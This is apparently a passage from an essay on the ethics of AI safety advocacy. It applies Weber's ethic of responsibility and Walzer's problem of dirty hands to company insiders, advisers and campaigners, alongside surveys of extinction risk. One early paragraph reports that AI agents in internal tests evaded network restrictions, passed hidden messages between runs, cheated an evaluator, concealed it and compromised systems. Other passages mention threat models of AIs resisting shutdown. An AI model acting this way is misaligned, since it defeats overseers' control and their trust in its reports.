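# Dirty hands and the ethic of responsibility in AI safety advocacy

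## Who are AI safety advocates, and what moral choices do they face?

An AI safety advocate is anyone who works to prevent an AI catastrophe by influencing companies, governments or the public, from inside or outside them. An AI catastrophe means human extinction, or a comparably severe and lasting loss of human control, caused by advanced AI. Some people who build AI, and some who only study it, think this could happen. The worry reached a wide public in 2023, when well-known researchers signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a one-sentence call to make the danger a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

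Anyone who takes that sentence literally faces awkward questions about whether they may take a salary from a company they think reckless, tell the public something simpler and more frightening than the evidence supports, or try to gain control of the decisions themselves. Philosophers discuss such cases as problems of dirty hands, in which someone does what is right on the whole by doing something that remains morally wrong.

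### What advocates fear, and why they think time is short

Most of the fear concerns loss of control. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives the usual account, in which people set an AI system's goals but the system may take dangerous or illegal steps to reach them. This matters more as companies hand work to agents, programs that carry out long tasks without supervision. The law blog Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* reports that, according to experts in the International AI Safety Report, a system would have to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist attempts to shut it down for people to lose control of it entirely.

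The vaguest part of the story is how such a system would then kill people. Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, suggested in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that it might trick a human into making and releasing a deadly virus.

The sense of urgency rests partly on events between May and July 2026. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) recounts how agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity tests got round network restrictions, passed messages between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People stopped them, but the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded that this offers no assurance about more capable systems. The incident is evidence about how agents behave, but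 much weaker evidence about whether they could ever cause catastrophic harm.

Advocates also expect AI to speed up its own development. In recursive self-improvement, each AI system designs a better one. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, writes that this idea was abstract and futuristic until recently, but that current systems' abilities in programming, mathematics and research now make it plausible. He also argues that nobody has a clear framework for thinking about how it would turn out. The 25 leading researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) disagreed about whether and when automated research would lead to runaway progress. Paul Christiano, a prominent researcher in alignment (the attempt to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend), is among the more alarmed. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers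 reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports that he sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

### How far experts disagree

AI Impacts, a research group that has polled AI researchers since 2016, published its latest survey in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. The group asked how likely future advances in AI are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023, and the mean was 18.3 per cent, according to the Hungarian outlet Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that a quarter of respondents gave 1 per cent or less and another quarter gave 25 per cent or more.

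The sample behind these numbers may not be representative. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, about a tenth of the recipients replied, and 1,580 people remained in the analysis. The organisation thinks the survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading companies, who publish less than they used to. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, declined to take part in the 2023 round because he thought many questions presupposed a doomer's perspective. If others declined for the same reason, the sample over-represents researchers who are worried about AI.

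Answers also depend on how the question is worded. Respondents gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042, compared with 2061 for respondents in 2016. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave 2098, and the researchers cannot fully explain the gap.

A different method gives a similar figure with a different meaning. Between May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked a standing panel of experts for the chance that AI directly causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period before 2100. The median expert gave 2 per cent if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10 per cent if it is rapid. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten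 governments into acting before a larger one.

Individual estimates run much higher and much lower. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, says in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026) that he believes the chance that "we all die" is about 50 per cent. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports on a poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts by the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University put the risk at 60 to 80 per cent before 2050, others called the risk low and the evidence very weak, and a third group said that nobody knows enough to estimate it.

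Among the sceptics, Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, told Broad and Metz in *AI could possibly end humanity* that "we are very far away" and that an escaped virus worries him far more than an escaped AI. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, says that making a pathogen is difficult in practice because one step out of order ruins the result. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that the predictions contain too little detail for anyone to disprove them. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks that centralised control of AI is the larger danger. His view matters to advocates because some of their proposals would centralise that control.

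Xing's point counts more against particular stories than against the general worry, because an advocate can reply that a more capable system would find a route nobody has described. Khlaaf objects to exactly this reply. Still, a doubtful risk is not necessarily negligible, and a reader of Hanania's article observed that a 2 per cent and a 17 per cent chance of extinction call for much the same policy. But they may not call for the same personal conduct, and an advocate considering a lie or a broken promise has more reason than a legislator to care which number is right.

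### The insider, the adviser and the campaigner

Evan Hubinger leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. His team looks for ways the company's safety methods could fail. He puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 per cent, and he has said that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He stayed at the company, while his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of gambling with everyone's lives.

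The case for staying is that the company will go on building whether or not Hubinger works there, and that his team may catch a fault that nobody else would. But his work and reputation may also help the company do what he fears. In a discussion of the essay *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, one commenter called safety-minded people who join such companies "enablers", while conceding that the word might seem harsh. People who stay can still speak out. Hsiao (2026) reported in *AI researchers urge international safeguards* that more than 1,100 employees and executives of leading AI companies called in July 2026 for an international framework that could deliberately slow development.

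Insiders must also decide how frankly to speak. In International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Coxon claims that executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and admit their fear in private. This is one departing employee's accusation, and Hubinger's public statements are blunt. Still, the temptation is easy to understand, because an executive who sounds alarmed may lose investors, customers or influence with ministers, and may tell himself that the cause would lose them too. Staying also raises a question of control, since someone who stays because the more careful company should lead is also hoping that a company no electorate chose will make the largest decisions.

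Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists alive, faces the same pressures as an adviser. He chairs the panel of more than 100 experts behind the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). The nations at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain commissioned the series. An advisory group with one nominee each from 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU advised on the report, but the experts had full discretion over its content. The experts make no specific policy recommendations, according to a summary by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources (*International AI safety report 2026*, 2025, updated June 2026). They report that expert opinion on loss of control varies widely.

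Bengio's personal view is much less balanced. He has described the present course as "playing Russian roulette with humanity", and in March he told Canada's House of Commons that models able to evade human control are "on the horizon" and that deploying them is unacceptable. This isn't deceitful, since anyone can read both the report and the testimony. But an adviser in his position has to choose how much alarm to express. Governments may stop listening if he expresses too much, but a minister may mistake an even tone for reassurance.

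He also has to choose whom to advise. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) describes a US administration that stresses winning the AI race against China, has moved to limit state regulation, and prefers voluntary testing to an industry-wide mandate. An expert who helps with the testing may improve it but may also make a weak policy look respectable. An official has more direct power than an adviser. In June 2026 the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models with a single directive, and a safety advocate inside government could hope to draft future directives.

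Campaigners try to persuade the public rather than a laboratory or a minister. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He says that the death of literally everyone is the most likely outcome. As far as anyone can tell, he believes this, so he is being candid, however extreme the claim sounds.

Summarising other people's opinions is harder. On TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington State, his colleague Aaron Scher said that the median view among researchers in the AI Impacts survey was "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". The question covered extinction or permanent disempowerment, and people could survive the latter. Scher was speaking off the cuff and hedged the figure, and nothing suggests he meant to mislead. But the short version is more frightening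 and easier to remember than the accurate one, so a campaigner who notices this has to choose which to use next time.

Campaigners' choice of allies raises moral questions, as an insider's salary does. Advocates are divided over whether to help the safer companies or press for a pause, and Astral Codex Ten's *What Deontological Bars?* notes that a mass movement for a pause might have to work with Steve Bannon, Bernie Sanders, and people who just object to a data centre near their homes. On power, a commenter on Richard Ngo's *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking* (2025) wanted advocates to be ready "to win power struggles over AI if necessary". Ngo himself had compared advocates to first responders, who are important but make a mess if they try to do the whole job.

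### Three views on doing wrong for a good result

Moral philosophers have names for the main positions on whether a good result can justify an act that would otherwise be wrong. Suppose a friend leaves her phone with you and you promise not to read her messages.

Consequentialism is the view that an act is right if its results are best. A consequentialist weighs the good that reading a friend's messages would do against the harm, including her hurt and loss of trust if she finds out. If a quick look would let you plan a much better birthday party, and she would certainly never know, consequentialism implies that you should look.

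Absolutism is the view that one must never do certain things, whatever the results. An absolutist about promises who has promised not to look at a friend's phone will not look even if the friend goes missing and her messages might show where she is. Absolutists usually keep the list of forbidden acts short, with killing the innocent at the top, so few would refuse to look in this case.

Threshold deontology falls between the two. On this view, moral prohibitions hold unless breaking them would prevent a great enough harm. A threshold deontologist keeps the promise and leaves the phone alone when only the party is at stake, even if breaking the promise would make everyone happier on balance, but reads the messages once the friend's life may depend on it.

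Extinction is an unusually hard case for these views. About 8.3 billion people are alive, so a lie that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million would save 8,300 lives in expectation. Hardly any ordinary lie does harm on that scale. But this calculation assumes the liar knows the lie will help, and exposure might instead discredit the campaign and raise the risk. Researchers at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the AI Impacts survey differ by a factor of 25 about the risk itself, and nobody has measured how one lie affects it. A consequentialist can therefore refuse to lie on consequentialist grounds. An absolutist about lying refuses regardless of the calculation. The threshold deontologist has the most to explain, because they must say how great and how probable a harm has to be to justify a lie, and whether the threshold applies to the whole catastrophe or only to the small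 part of it that one advocate could prevent.

### Why Weber and Walzer apply to people without office

The German sociologist Max Weber and the American political philosopher Michael Walzer wrote about politicians, who command police and armies and act in other people's names. Most AI safety advocates do neither, but their demands are still political. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* says that "AI safety is politics" because advocates want governments to regulate computing power, control exports, impose liability on very rich companies and sign treaties with rivals. Each of these depends on the state's power to compel. If advocates win a law and a government then abuses it, they contributed to the result.

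Weber's definition of politics includes AI safety advocates, since it covers any effort to influence how power is distributed. He contrasted an ethic of conviction, on which one acts on principle and does not answer for the results, with an ethic of responsibility, on which one answers for the foreseeable results. This contrast applies to Hubinger or Soares as easily as to a chancellor. Walzer's problem of dirty hands also applies, because an advocate who shades the truth to get a treaty signed does roughly the same thing to the public as a minister who shades it to get a bill passed.

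The comparison with politicians is imperfect in one respect, because nobody elected Hubinger, Bengio or Soares. Voters give politicians some sort of permission to act for them by electing them, and can later remove them. One could argue that the lack of an election makes wrongdoing on the public's behalf harder to excuse in the advocates' case, or that it matters less, since they can't compel anyone until an officeholder agrees with them.

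## What is Weber's ethic of responsibility, and which advocates follow it?

Max Weber gave the lecture *Politics as Vocation* (1919) to students in Munich in January 1919, two months after Germany lost the First World War and a revolution ended the monarchy. Most of the lecture is about states, parties and officials. He turned to the moral question only near the end, in a passage aimed at young people who admired pacifism or revolution.

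Weber first set aside good intentions as a way to judge political action. The revolutionaries of his day used violence much as the old regime had, and justified it by their noble aims. Weber replied that their opponents claimed noble aims too, with complete sincerity. Since every side can claim them, he thought the moral question had to be about the means.

### The Sermon on the Mount

Some ethics rule out certain means altogether. Weber's example was the Sermon on the Mount in Matthew's gospel, where Jesus tells his followers to love their enemies and turn the other cheek. Weber thought that people who liked to quote it rarely took it seriously enough. He said it is all or nothing, and one can't get on and off it like a cab. Jesus told a rich young man to give away everything he owned, and that commandment holds whether or not anyone else obeys. A politician would reasonably object that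 this achieves nothing unless all the rich do it, and would propose a tax, which means compelling people. Weber thought that living by such an ethic gives a person dignity only if they follow it in everything, as Francis of Assisi did, and that turning the other cheek only now and then is undignified.

Weber argued that anyone who really follows the gospel shouldn't go on strike, because a strike is a form of compulsion, and should certainly stop talking about revolution. Politicians, he said, must follow the reverse of Jesus's rule and resist evil by force, or they are responsible when it wins. His main example was the pacifists who had recently urged German soldiers to lay down their arms, hoping to end the First World War and all later wars. He thought a peace with no gains for anyone would have discredited war far better, since every nation would have asked what the fighting had been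 for. Instead the victors profited, which made the war worthwhile for them.

He blamed this on conduct that had made resistance impossible. That is doubtful, because the Allies had largely beaten the German army in the field by the autumn of 1918. But the example shows the kind of mistake he meant, where people acting on a pure motive help bring about what they hate. He made the same complaint about those who treat truthfulness as an absolute duty.

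### The two maxims

Weber drew from these cases his distinction between two maxims, which he called irreconcilably opposed. Under the ethic of responsibility (*Verantwortungsethik*), a person must answer for the foreseeable results of their actions. Under the ethic of conviction (*Gesinnungsethik*), a person does what is right and, as Weber put it in religious terms, "leaves the results with the Lord".

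*Gesinnungsethik* is hard to translate. *Responsibility and ultimate ends in the age of the unforeseeable* (Pellizzoni, 2018) lists "intention", "conviction" and "ultimate ends" among the English versions, and the best-known translation of the lecture, by Hans Gerth and C. Wright Mills, uses "ethic of ultimate ends". That phrase can mislead, because Weber thought every serious politician serves some ultimate end, and the two ethics differ in what their followers take responsibility for.

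Weber illustrates the ethic of conviction with a syndicalist, a member of the radical trade-union movement that hoped to overthrow capitalism through strikes and other direct action. Weber says you may prove to him that his next action will strengthen the reactionaries, bring more oppression on his own class and slow its rise, and it will make no impression on him. If things end badly, he blames the world, other people's stupidity, or God for making them that way. He feels responsible only for keeping alive the flame of protest against an unjust social order. His actions are quite irrational if judged by their chances of success, and their value lies in the example they set.

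A politician who follows the ethic of responsibility allows for what Weber calls the average deficiencies of people. Weber borrows from the philosopher Johann Gottlieb Fichte the view that one has no right to assume that people are good. If a policy fails because officials are dishonest or rivals break their word, and the politician could have foreseen this, he has to count the failure as his own. By this demanding standard, an AI safety advocate who campaigns for a law has to consider how lobbyists will change it, and one who publishes a frightening estimate has to consider how newspapers will shorten it.

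### Dangerous means

The ethic of responsibility holds people answerable for the results of their actions, but it doesn't settle which results justify harmful means. Weber said that reaching a good end often takes "morally dubious means or at least dangerous ones", and that no ethics in the world can settle when, or how far, the end justifies them. He pointed to the Zimmerwald faction, revolutionary socialists who opposed the First World War but would have chosen some more years of it followed by a revolution over immediate peace without one. Weber thought every trained socialist knew that a revolution at that point would produce only another capitalist economy, without its feudal leftovers. A convinced socialist could decide that this result didn't justify more years of war, but neither socialism nor any other ethic determines how much war a somewhat better economy would justify.

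Neither ethic removes the problem of dirty hands. A consistent follower of the ethic of conviction has to refuse every morally dangerous means, but Weber observed that few manage it, since people who have just preached love often call for one last violent deed. A follower of the ethic of responsibility may use such means but has no formula for deciding when. Weber's colleague F. W. Foerster tried to resolve the problem by arguing that only good comes from good and only evil from evil. If he were right, advocates could choose morally clean methods and trust that the results would be good. Weber thought that all of history, and any frank look at everyday life, showed the opposite, and he called anyone who failed to see this a political infant.

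Weber tied the moral problem of politics to violence. He defined a state as a community that successfully claims the monopoly of legitimate physical force within a territory. States mostly get by without using force, but force is what sets them apart, and anyone who tries to influence a state is trying to influence how it uses force. A leader who fights for a cause by force also needs followers and has to reward them, if only with the pleasure of hating the other side. What the leader achieves then depends on the followers' motives, which Weber thought were mostly base.

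The laws that AI safety advocates want depend on force. A limit on computing power, for example, needs inspectors, fines and ultimately police, so even a gentle advocate of one wants force held in reserve. On Weber's view, advocates would also be responsible for allies who joined because they disliked technology companies or foreigners, and who carried on after the advocates wanted to stop.

### Two misreadings

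The ethic of responsibility differs from consequentialism, though readers often confuse them and both require attention to results. Weber says no ethics can determine when the end justifies the means, whereas a consequentialist says it does whenever the total result is better than that of any alternative. Weber also thought that people choose the cause they serve as a matter of faith, so no calculation could tell a politician whether to serve the nation, humanity or God. And he held that a politician who uses violence endangers his soul even when he acts responsibly, which would be hard to make sense of if only good results mattered.

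Weber rejected equating conviction with irresponsibility, or responsibility with unprincipled opportunism. Pellizzoni goes further and argues that acting on principle can be the only rational course when nobody can reliably foresee the results. Weber held people responsible only for foreseeable results, so where results can't be foreseen, a principle may be the best guide. One of Pellizzoni's cases is a shopper who refuses to buy clothes from sweatshops. She can't trace the effects of her refusal along a global supply chain, and a successful boycott may even leave the workers without jobs, but her refusal isn't irrational.

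Much about AI is uncertain in this way. Researchers disagree widely about the risk itself, and forecasts of how a treaty or a new laboratory would change it are even less certain. If Pellizzoni is right, principle should play a larger part in such a field. He doesn't think this is always good, because uncertainty can also serve as an excuse. Innovators point to their good aims and the impossibility of foreseeing harm, and leave other people to bear the consequences. He calls the outcome "organized irresponsibility", a phrase from the sociologist Ulrich Beck.

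### "Here I stand; I can do no other"

Weber contrasted the two ethics but concluded that only someone who has both is fit for politics. He guessed that nine in ten idealists who declare that the world is stupid and base, and that they are not, were windbags. But he found it "immensely moving" when a mature person who feels deeply responsible for results reaches a point where he says, "Here I stand; I can do no other." Tradition attributes the words to Martin Luther, who refused to recant before the imperial assembly at Worms in 1521. Such a person has carefully considered the results and still found something he can't do, or can't leave undone. To that extent, Weber thought, the two ethics complete each other.

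Scholars disagree about how this fits with Weber's claim that the two ethics are "irreconcilably opposed". Pellizzoni describes a common solution that gives priority to responsibility. Wolfgang Schluchter reads the lecture as devaluing the ethic of conviction, and Rogers Brubaker thinks the responsible politician uses his values to choose and weigh ends, then calculates the means. Pellizzoni objects that a value that can be traded off this way is no longer an unconditional principle. He thinks Weber was describing a conflict that politicians live with every day, and offered no way to resolve it.

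Michael Walzer's complaint is more practical. In a footnote to *Political Action* (1973), he regrets that Weber does not suggest "just where that point is or even where it might be". The gap matters in cases like Jacob Coxon's. The Indian Express' *Religious scholars met with Anthropic* recalls his resignation as an Anthropic researcher and his warning that AI's own builders thought it might wipe out humanity within the decade. His decision fits Weber's description if he weighed what he could do by staying and found that he couldn't go on. It also fits a calculation that resigning publicly would do more good than his research.

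Evan Hubinger, who stayed, could say Luther's "I could do no other" just as sincerely. Weber gives no way of telling which of them is right, and may have thought there was none, since he said that one cannot prescribe to anyone which ethic to follow, or when. This is a poor answer for everyone else. If an advocate's choice affects the public, the public learns something about the advocate's conscience from Luther's words, but very little about whether the choice was a good one.

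### Does the moral danger lie in violence?

Weber wrote of demons and diabolic powers in violence, and in 2023 the political theorist Christopher Finlay tried to explain the idea in plainer terms. In his neo-Weberian account of dirty hands, violence as such, and not only torture or terrorism, tends to involve a politician in wrongdoing even when he is right to use it. Finlay locates the distinctive evil of violence in the power it gives, rather than in the harm people use it to inflict. Using violence on someone means choosing a method that takes away their means of escape or defence, so that for a time they live at another person's mercy. Republican political philosophers call this domination, and it usually spreads beyond the target. An assassin who walks up to a victim may dominate only one person, but a sniper covering a doorway has the power of life and death over everyone who comes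 through it, and drone operators watching a whole province have it over everyone who lives there.

Finlay adds that a leader who authorises violence puts weapons in the hands of people with bad motives, which repeats Weber's point about average failings. He also argues that the good achieved can rarely be shown to outweigh the harm. Political violence typically defends or founds a whole order of law and moral values, not just particular lives or goods. People weigh harms by the values they hold, so they have no scale for weighing the survival of those values themselves.

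He grants that lying and promise-breaking might also dirty people's hands. He suggests, without defending the idea, that they resemble violence because they too take power over others. If so, his account would apply directly to AI safety advocates, since a campaigner who deceives voters takes a decision away from them. It would also apply to an international authority that could search any data centre in the world. Unless laws or voters controlled it, that authority would dominate many people who never meant to build anything dangerous.

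In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands*, Tony Coady argues that Weber contrasts the two ethics too starkly, which causes confusion. Absolutists refuse certain acts whatever the results, but they still have plenty of room to weigh results in other decisions, and people who reject absolute prohibitions needn't consider only results. Coady also thinks Weber overstated the role of violence in politics, though he finds this understandable given the circumstances in which Weber wrote. And he doubts that much of what people call dirty in politics is wrong at all. A prime minister who gives a post to a competent coalition partner over a better-qualified friend has done something disappointing, but far less serious than torture or gross deceit.

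Coady seems right about most advocates' daily work. Someone who lobbies for a reporting requirement relies on violence only as remotely as anyone who votes for a law. Finlay's analysis fits better the closer a proposal comes to surveillance, sabotage or threats of war. Coady's remark about absolutists also makes it harder to sort people into two camps, since an advocate can refuse ever to lie and still judge every other choice by its expected results.

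### Insiders and campaigners

People still sort AI safety advocates in roughly Weber's way. In this view, those who work inside AI companies accept a dangerous world and try to improve the outcome, while those who campaign for a pause keep the protest alive. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, came close to this view in a January 2026 essay. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger thezvi quotes him warning against "doomerism", which he defined partly as thinking about AI risks "in a quasi-religious way", and criticising people who called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. Thezvi thinks this misdescribes people more worried than Amodei and serves mainly to lower their status.

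The insiders' own reasoning also sounds like Weber's. The Week's *Anthropic* cites the journalist Jasmine Sun, who summarizes Amodei as believing that powerful AI might destroy humanity and that survival depends on his company building superintelligence before "less responsible" competitors do. According to NDTV's *Co-Founders Pledged To Donate 80% Of Our Wealth*, he also wrote that the race is so tempting that nobody can trust the people in it to slow down, however great the danger. Weber's responsible politician starts from a similar premise, refusing to assume that people are good.

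But campaigners also argue from consequences. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, wants people to stop building because he believes the forecast in the title. Weber's syndicalist differs in that no forecast could change his mind. A campaigner who stopped calling for a pause after learning that it would make extinction more likely would be following the ethic of responsibility. The camps disagree mostly about facts, such as how dangerous the systems are, whether rivals would keep building, and whether governments could agree on a pause and enforce it.

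The two arguments are alike, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an insider puts the risk of catastrophe at 30 per cent if a careless company reaches superintelligence first and 15 per cent if a careful one does. If her work makes the careful company one percentage point more likely to win, she lowers the total risk by 0.15 points. Suppose a campaigner puts the risk at 30 per cent without a pause and 15 per cent with a good one. If his campaign makes a good pause one point more likely, he also lowers the risk by 0.15 points. Either of them may also do harm that these sums leave out. If the insider's work speeds up the whole race and adds 0.2 points to the risk, she has raised the risk overall. If a botched pause would carry a risk of 45 per cent, and the campaign also makes that one point more likely, the total risk is unchanged.

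Both camps also contain people who act from conviction. One example is a campaigner who would protest even if he were certain to fail, because he believes no company may gamble with other people's lives without asking them. Another is an insider who says that her own work is purely on safety and that what the company does with it is the company's affair, which leaves responsibility for the results to her employer. The Week cites a former Anthropic employee who says that many staff believe they are building AI to benefit all humanity, and so think it "responsible" for the firm to acquire more power. Weber would have objected to that use of the word, since he told revolutionaries that faith in their own good purpose did not show that their means were justified.

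### What each would answer for

Under Weber's ethic of responsibility, advocates who cite a forecast must accept blame if it proves wrong, to the extent that they could have foreseen the error.

An insider like Hubinger relies on the forecast that others would build dangerous AI whatever his company did. If that is false, and rivals raced partly because Anthropic did, then he helped to cause what he hoped to prevent. A speaker in Carnegie Council's *Geopolitics in an Era of AGI* compared the AI race between the United States and China to the making of an earlier destructive weapon out of a fear that turned out to be mistaken. This description fits the Manhattan Project, which many scientists joined because they feared a German atomic bomb. Weber holds people responsible only for foreseeable results, so he would excuse them for acting on that fear, which was reasonable when they joined. He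 would excuse them less from late 1944, when evidence emerged that Germany had no prospect of a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project then, but nearly all his colleagues stayed.

Insiders also rely on a forecast about their own company. In AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, co-director Sarah Myers West describes Anthropic's responsible scaling policy as a commitment to stop building if the company could no longer keep its tools safe. Anthropic loosened the pledge in February 2026. An employee who joined because of the pledge didn't make that decision. But giving way to competition is as clear an example of an average failing as any, and a month earlier Amodei had written that nobody in the race could be trusted to slow it, which would include Anthropic. An insider who now blames management is making the same excuse as the syndicalist,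 unless he had good reason to think this company would be an exception.

Campaigning for a pause could make things worse. The essay *We're not ready* warns that calling for a pause now might produce only a partial one, although its author thinks that training even slightly bigger models adds to the danger. Some countries might pause while researchers moved to others. A government might temporarily ban large training runs but leave companies free to improve their algorithms and accumulate hardware. Once companies found a way round the ban, or the public concluded that the pause advocates had "cried wolf", progress could be much faster, and the international race more intense, than if nobody had paused.

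Under the ethic of responsibility, a campaigner who wants a worldwide, enforced pause is responsible for the effects of the pause he is likely to get, which may be weaker because legislators weaken bills and governments cheat on treaties. If the danger turns out to be small, he is also responsible for the medicines the pause delayed and for any powers that governments took to enforce it and then kept.

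Critics have published these warnings, so neither an insider nor a campaigner can claim that nobody could have known. It is less clear how much blame an advocate deserves for a bad result they foresaw only as a possibility. Weber wrote of foreseeable results but did not say how probable they had to be. Perhaps it is fairest to expect advocates to look for such possibilities and change course when the evidence turns against their approach. In most of politics, voters and historians can check afterwards whether someone did this. If an insider's safety work fails, or a campaigner's botched pause speeds up the AI race, there may be nobody left to check. Each would therefore have to say now what evidence would make them resign from the company or drop the campaign.

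## How can an act be right and still leave the person who does it guilty?

Weber told politicians to answer for the results of what they do, but he said less about what someone owes when using a bad method was the right choice and turned out well. Michael Walzer's *Political Action* argues that an act can be exactly right, judged by its results, and still leave the person who does it guilty of a moral wrong. Most people would at first think that such a person owes nothing, since nobody needs to apologise for doing the right thing.

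Walzer's article grew out of a debate about the rules of war. Thomas Nagel worried that a person could face a choice in which every option was wrong, for instance when the only way to avert a disaster was to break an important principle. R. B. Brandt thought that careful calculation would always identify a right option. R. M. Hare thought that such conflicts were only apparent, because simple rules learned in childhood sometimes clash with better-considered principles, which then settle the matter. Walzer sided with Nagel and added that a politician should sometimes break the principle and accept the guilt. He took the phrase "dirty hands" from a play by Jean-Paul Sartre, in which a Communist leader asks a young comrade whether he thinks anyone can "govern innocently", which Walzer thought was impossible.

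### The ward boss and the hidden bombs

Walzer's first example is a decent candidate who ought to win an election but needs the help of a dishonest ward boss, a local party organiser who can deliver votes. In return, the boss wants contracts for building schools over the next four years. The candidate won't even let his aides work out how the deal would affect the campaign. If he just feels unclean at the thought of dealing with this man, Walzer doesn't find his reluctance very interesting. But he may have reasons for it. Some of his supporters back him because they believe he would never make such a deal. He may suspect that he cares more about his career than about the cause. Making deals now may stop him later from doing the things that make winning worthwhile, and the deal itself is dishonest.

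Walzer thinks that if enough is at stake, the candidate should make the deal anyway, and his supporters should hope that he does. They should also want him to be the one who makes it, because he has scruples. Bernard Williams developed this thought into an argument about reluctance. Afterwards the candidate will believe he is guilty, and Walzer thinks he will be correct.

An AI safety advocate could easily face a deal like this. Suppose a campaign group needs one more committee vote for a law on dangerous AI, and a senator offers his in return for the group's endorsement of a grant to his donor's company. The group's director might share all the candidate's worries. On Walzer's view, she should make the deal if the law matters enough, but she shouldn't tell herself afterwards that she did nothing wrong.

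In the harsher example, a politician wins office by promising to end a long colonial war. He goes to the colonial capital to negotiate with the rebels and arrives in the middle of a terrorist campaign. His officials ask him to authorise the torture of a captured rebel leader who knows, or probably knows, the location of several bombs in apartment buildings that will go off within twenty-four hours. He gives the order, even though he believes that torture is always wrong and often said so during his election campaign.

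Walzer thinks we should expect guilt from this politician, not just sadness. Augustine described a soldier who feels melancholy about killing in a just war but has done nothing wrong. The politician has committed a moral crime against the prisoner, who doesn't deserve torture whatever his part in the bombing. Admitting his guilt and bearing it is the only evidence the politician can give that he is good enough for politics and not too good for it. Walzer wrote of the moral politician, "It is by his dirty hands that we know him." According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Walzer later allowed dirty hands only when a whole community's survival is at stake, and neither of these examples comes near that.

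### Three consequentialist replies

A consequentialist would say that both men made the right decision in a hard case and perhaps deserve to be honoured for it. Walzer considers three defences of this view.

One approach is to judge every decision on its own merits, by the options, the available knowledge and the likely results. Someone brought up to decide this way would have no inhibitions to overcome. He could make serious mistakes, but as long as he calculated in good faith his hands would stay clean, even when he lied or tortured. Walzer finds this an improbable picture of how anyone lives, because people share moral rules with others, come up against them, and have to explain themselves when they break them.

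A consequentialist can accept rules as guidelines, which summarize what has worked in the past and help people see when to think hard because an act usually turns out badly. On this view, someone who breaks a rule for a good reason may feel proud of it. Walzer observes that people rarely do. When they defend themselves, they offer excuses as well as justifications, a distinction he takes from J. L. Austin. A justification typically denies fault, while an excuse typically admits it. Hamlet does both when he tells his mother "I must be cruel only to be kind". He admits that he is being cruel, and he justifies it by the kindness he expects to come of it.

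The subtlest reply makes room for guilt. People who calculate in every case will often get it wrong, so it is better if they value the rules a little more than the calculation warrants and feel guilty when they break them. Someone who expects to feel guilty will not break a rule until a disaster is close and almost certain. Walzer answers that a man who feels guilty believes he did wrong. If a philosopher convinces him that he did nothing wrong and that his guilt is merely useful, he will probably stop feeling it, so the theory works best if the people it describes don't believe it.

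This reply also implies that innocent people should suffer. Walzer thinks that other people should help someone who is innocent to get rid of his guilt, and he gives the example of a firing squad. Commonly, some of the men receive rifles loaded with blanks, and nobody tells them which. If the execution is just, the trick is a kindness that spares innocent men a painful feeling. But suppose one of the men believes that the prisoner is innocent, and takes part for some overriding political reason. If he holds that belief seriously, he knows that he is guilty, and the blanks can't comfort him. Someone on a large staff who thinks her employer's project is wrong can take a similar comfort, since she may never learn whether her own work made any difference.

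In a footnote, Walzer discusses a position he finds in the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, on which guilt depends on results. If a lie brings about the hoped-for peace, the liar is not guilty, and if it doesn't, he has committed a crime. Walzer grants that the successful liar will feel relieved, but sees no reason for him to think himself justified. Results have many causes, often lucky ones, and "history has no powers of absolution". An advocate who lied to help humanity survive couldn't count on its survival to vindicate her, because humanity might have survived without her lie, and she would probably never find out.

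Walzer's answers rely heavily on how people talk and feel when they break a rule. He acknowledges this, and thinks that if ordinary opinion resists consequentialism, philosophers may be able to learn from it. A consequentialist can still reply that ordinary opinion is mistaken.

### Is it just the lesser evil?

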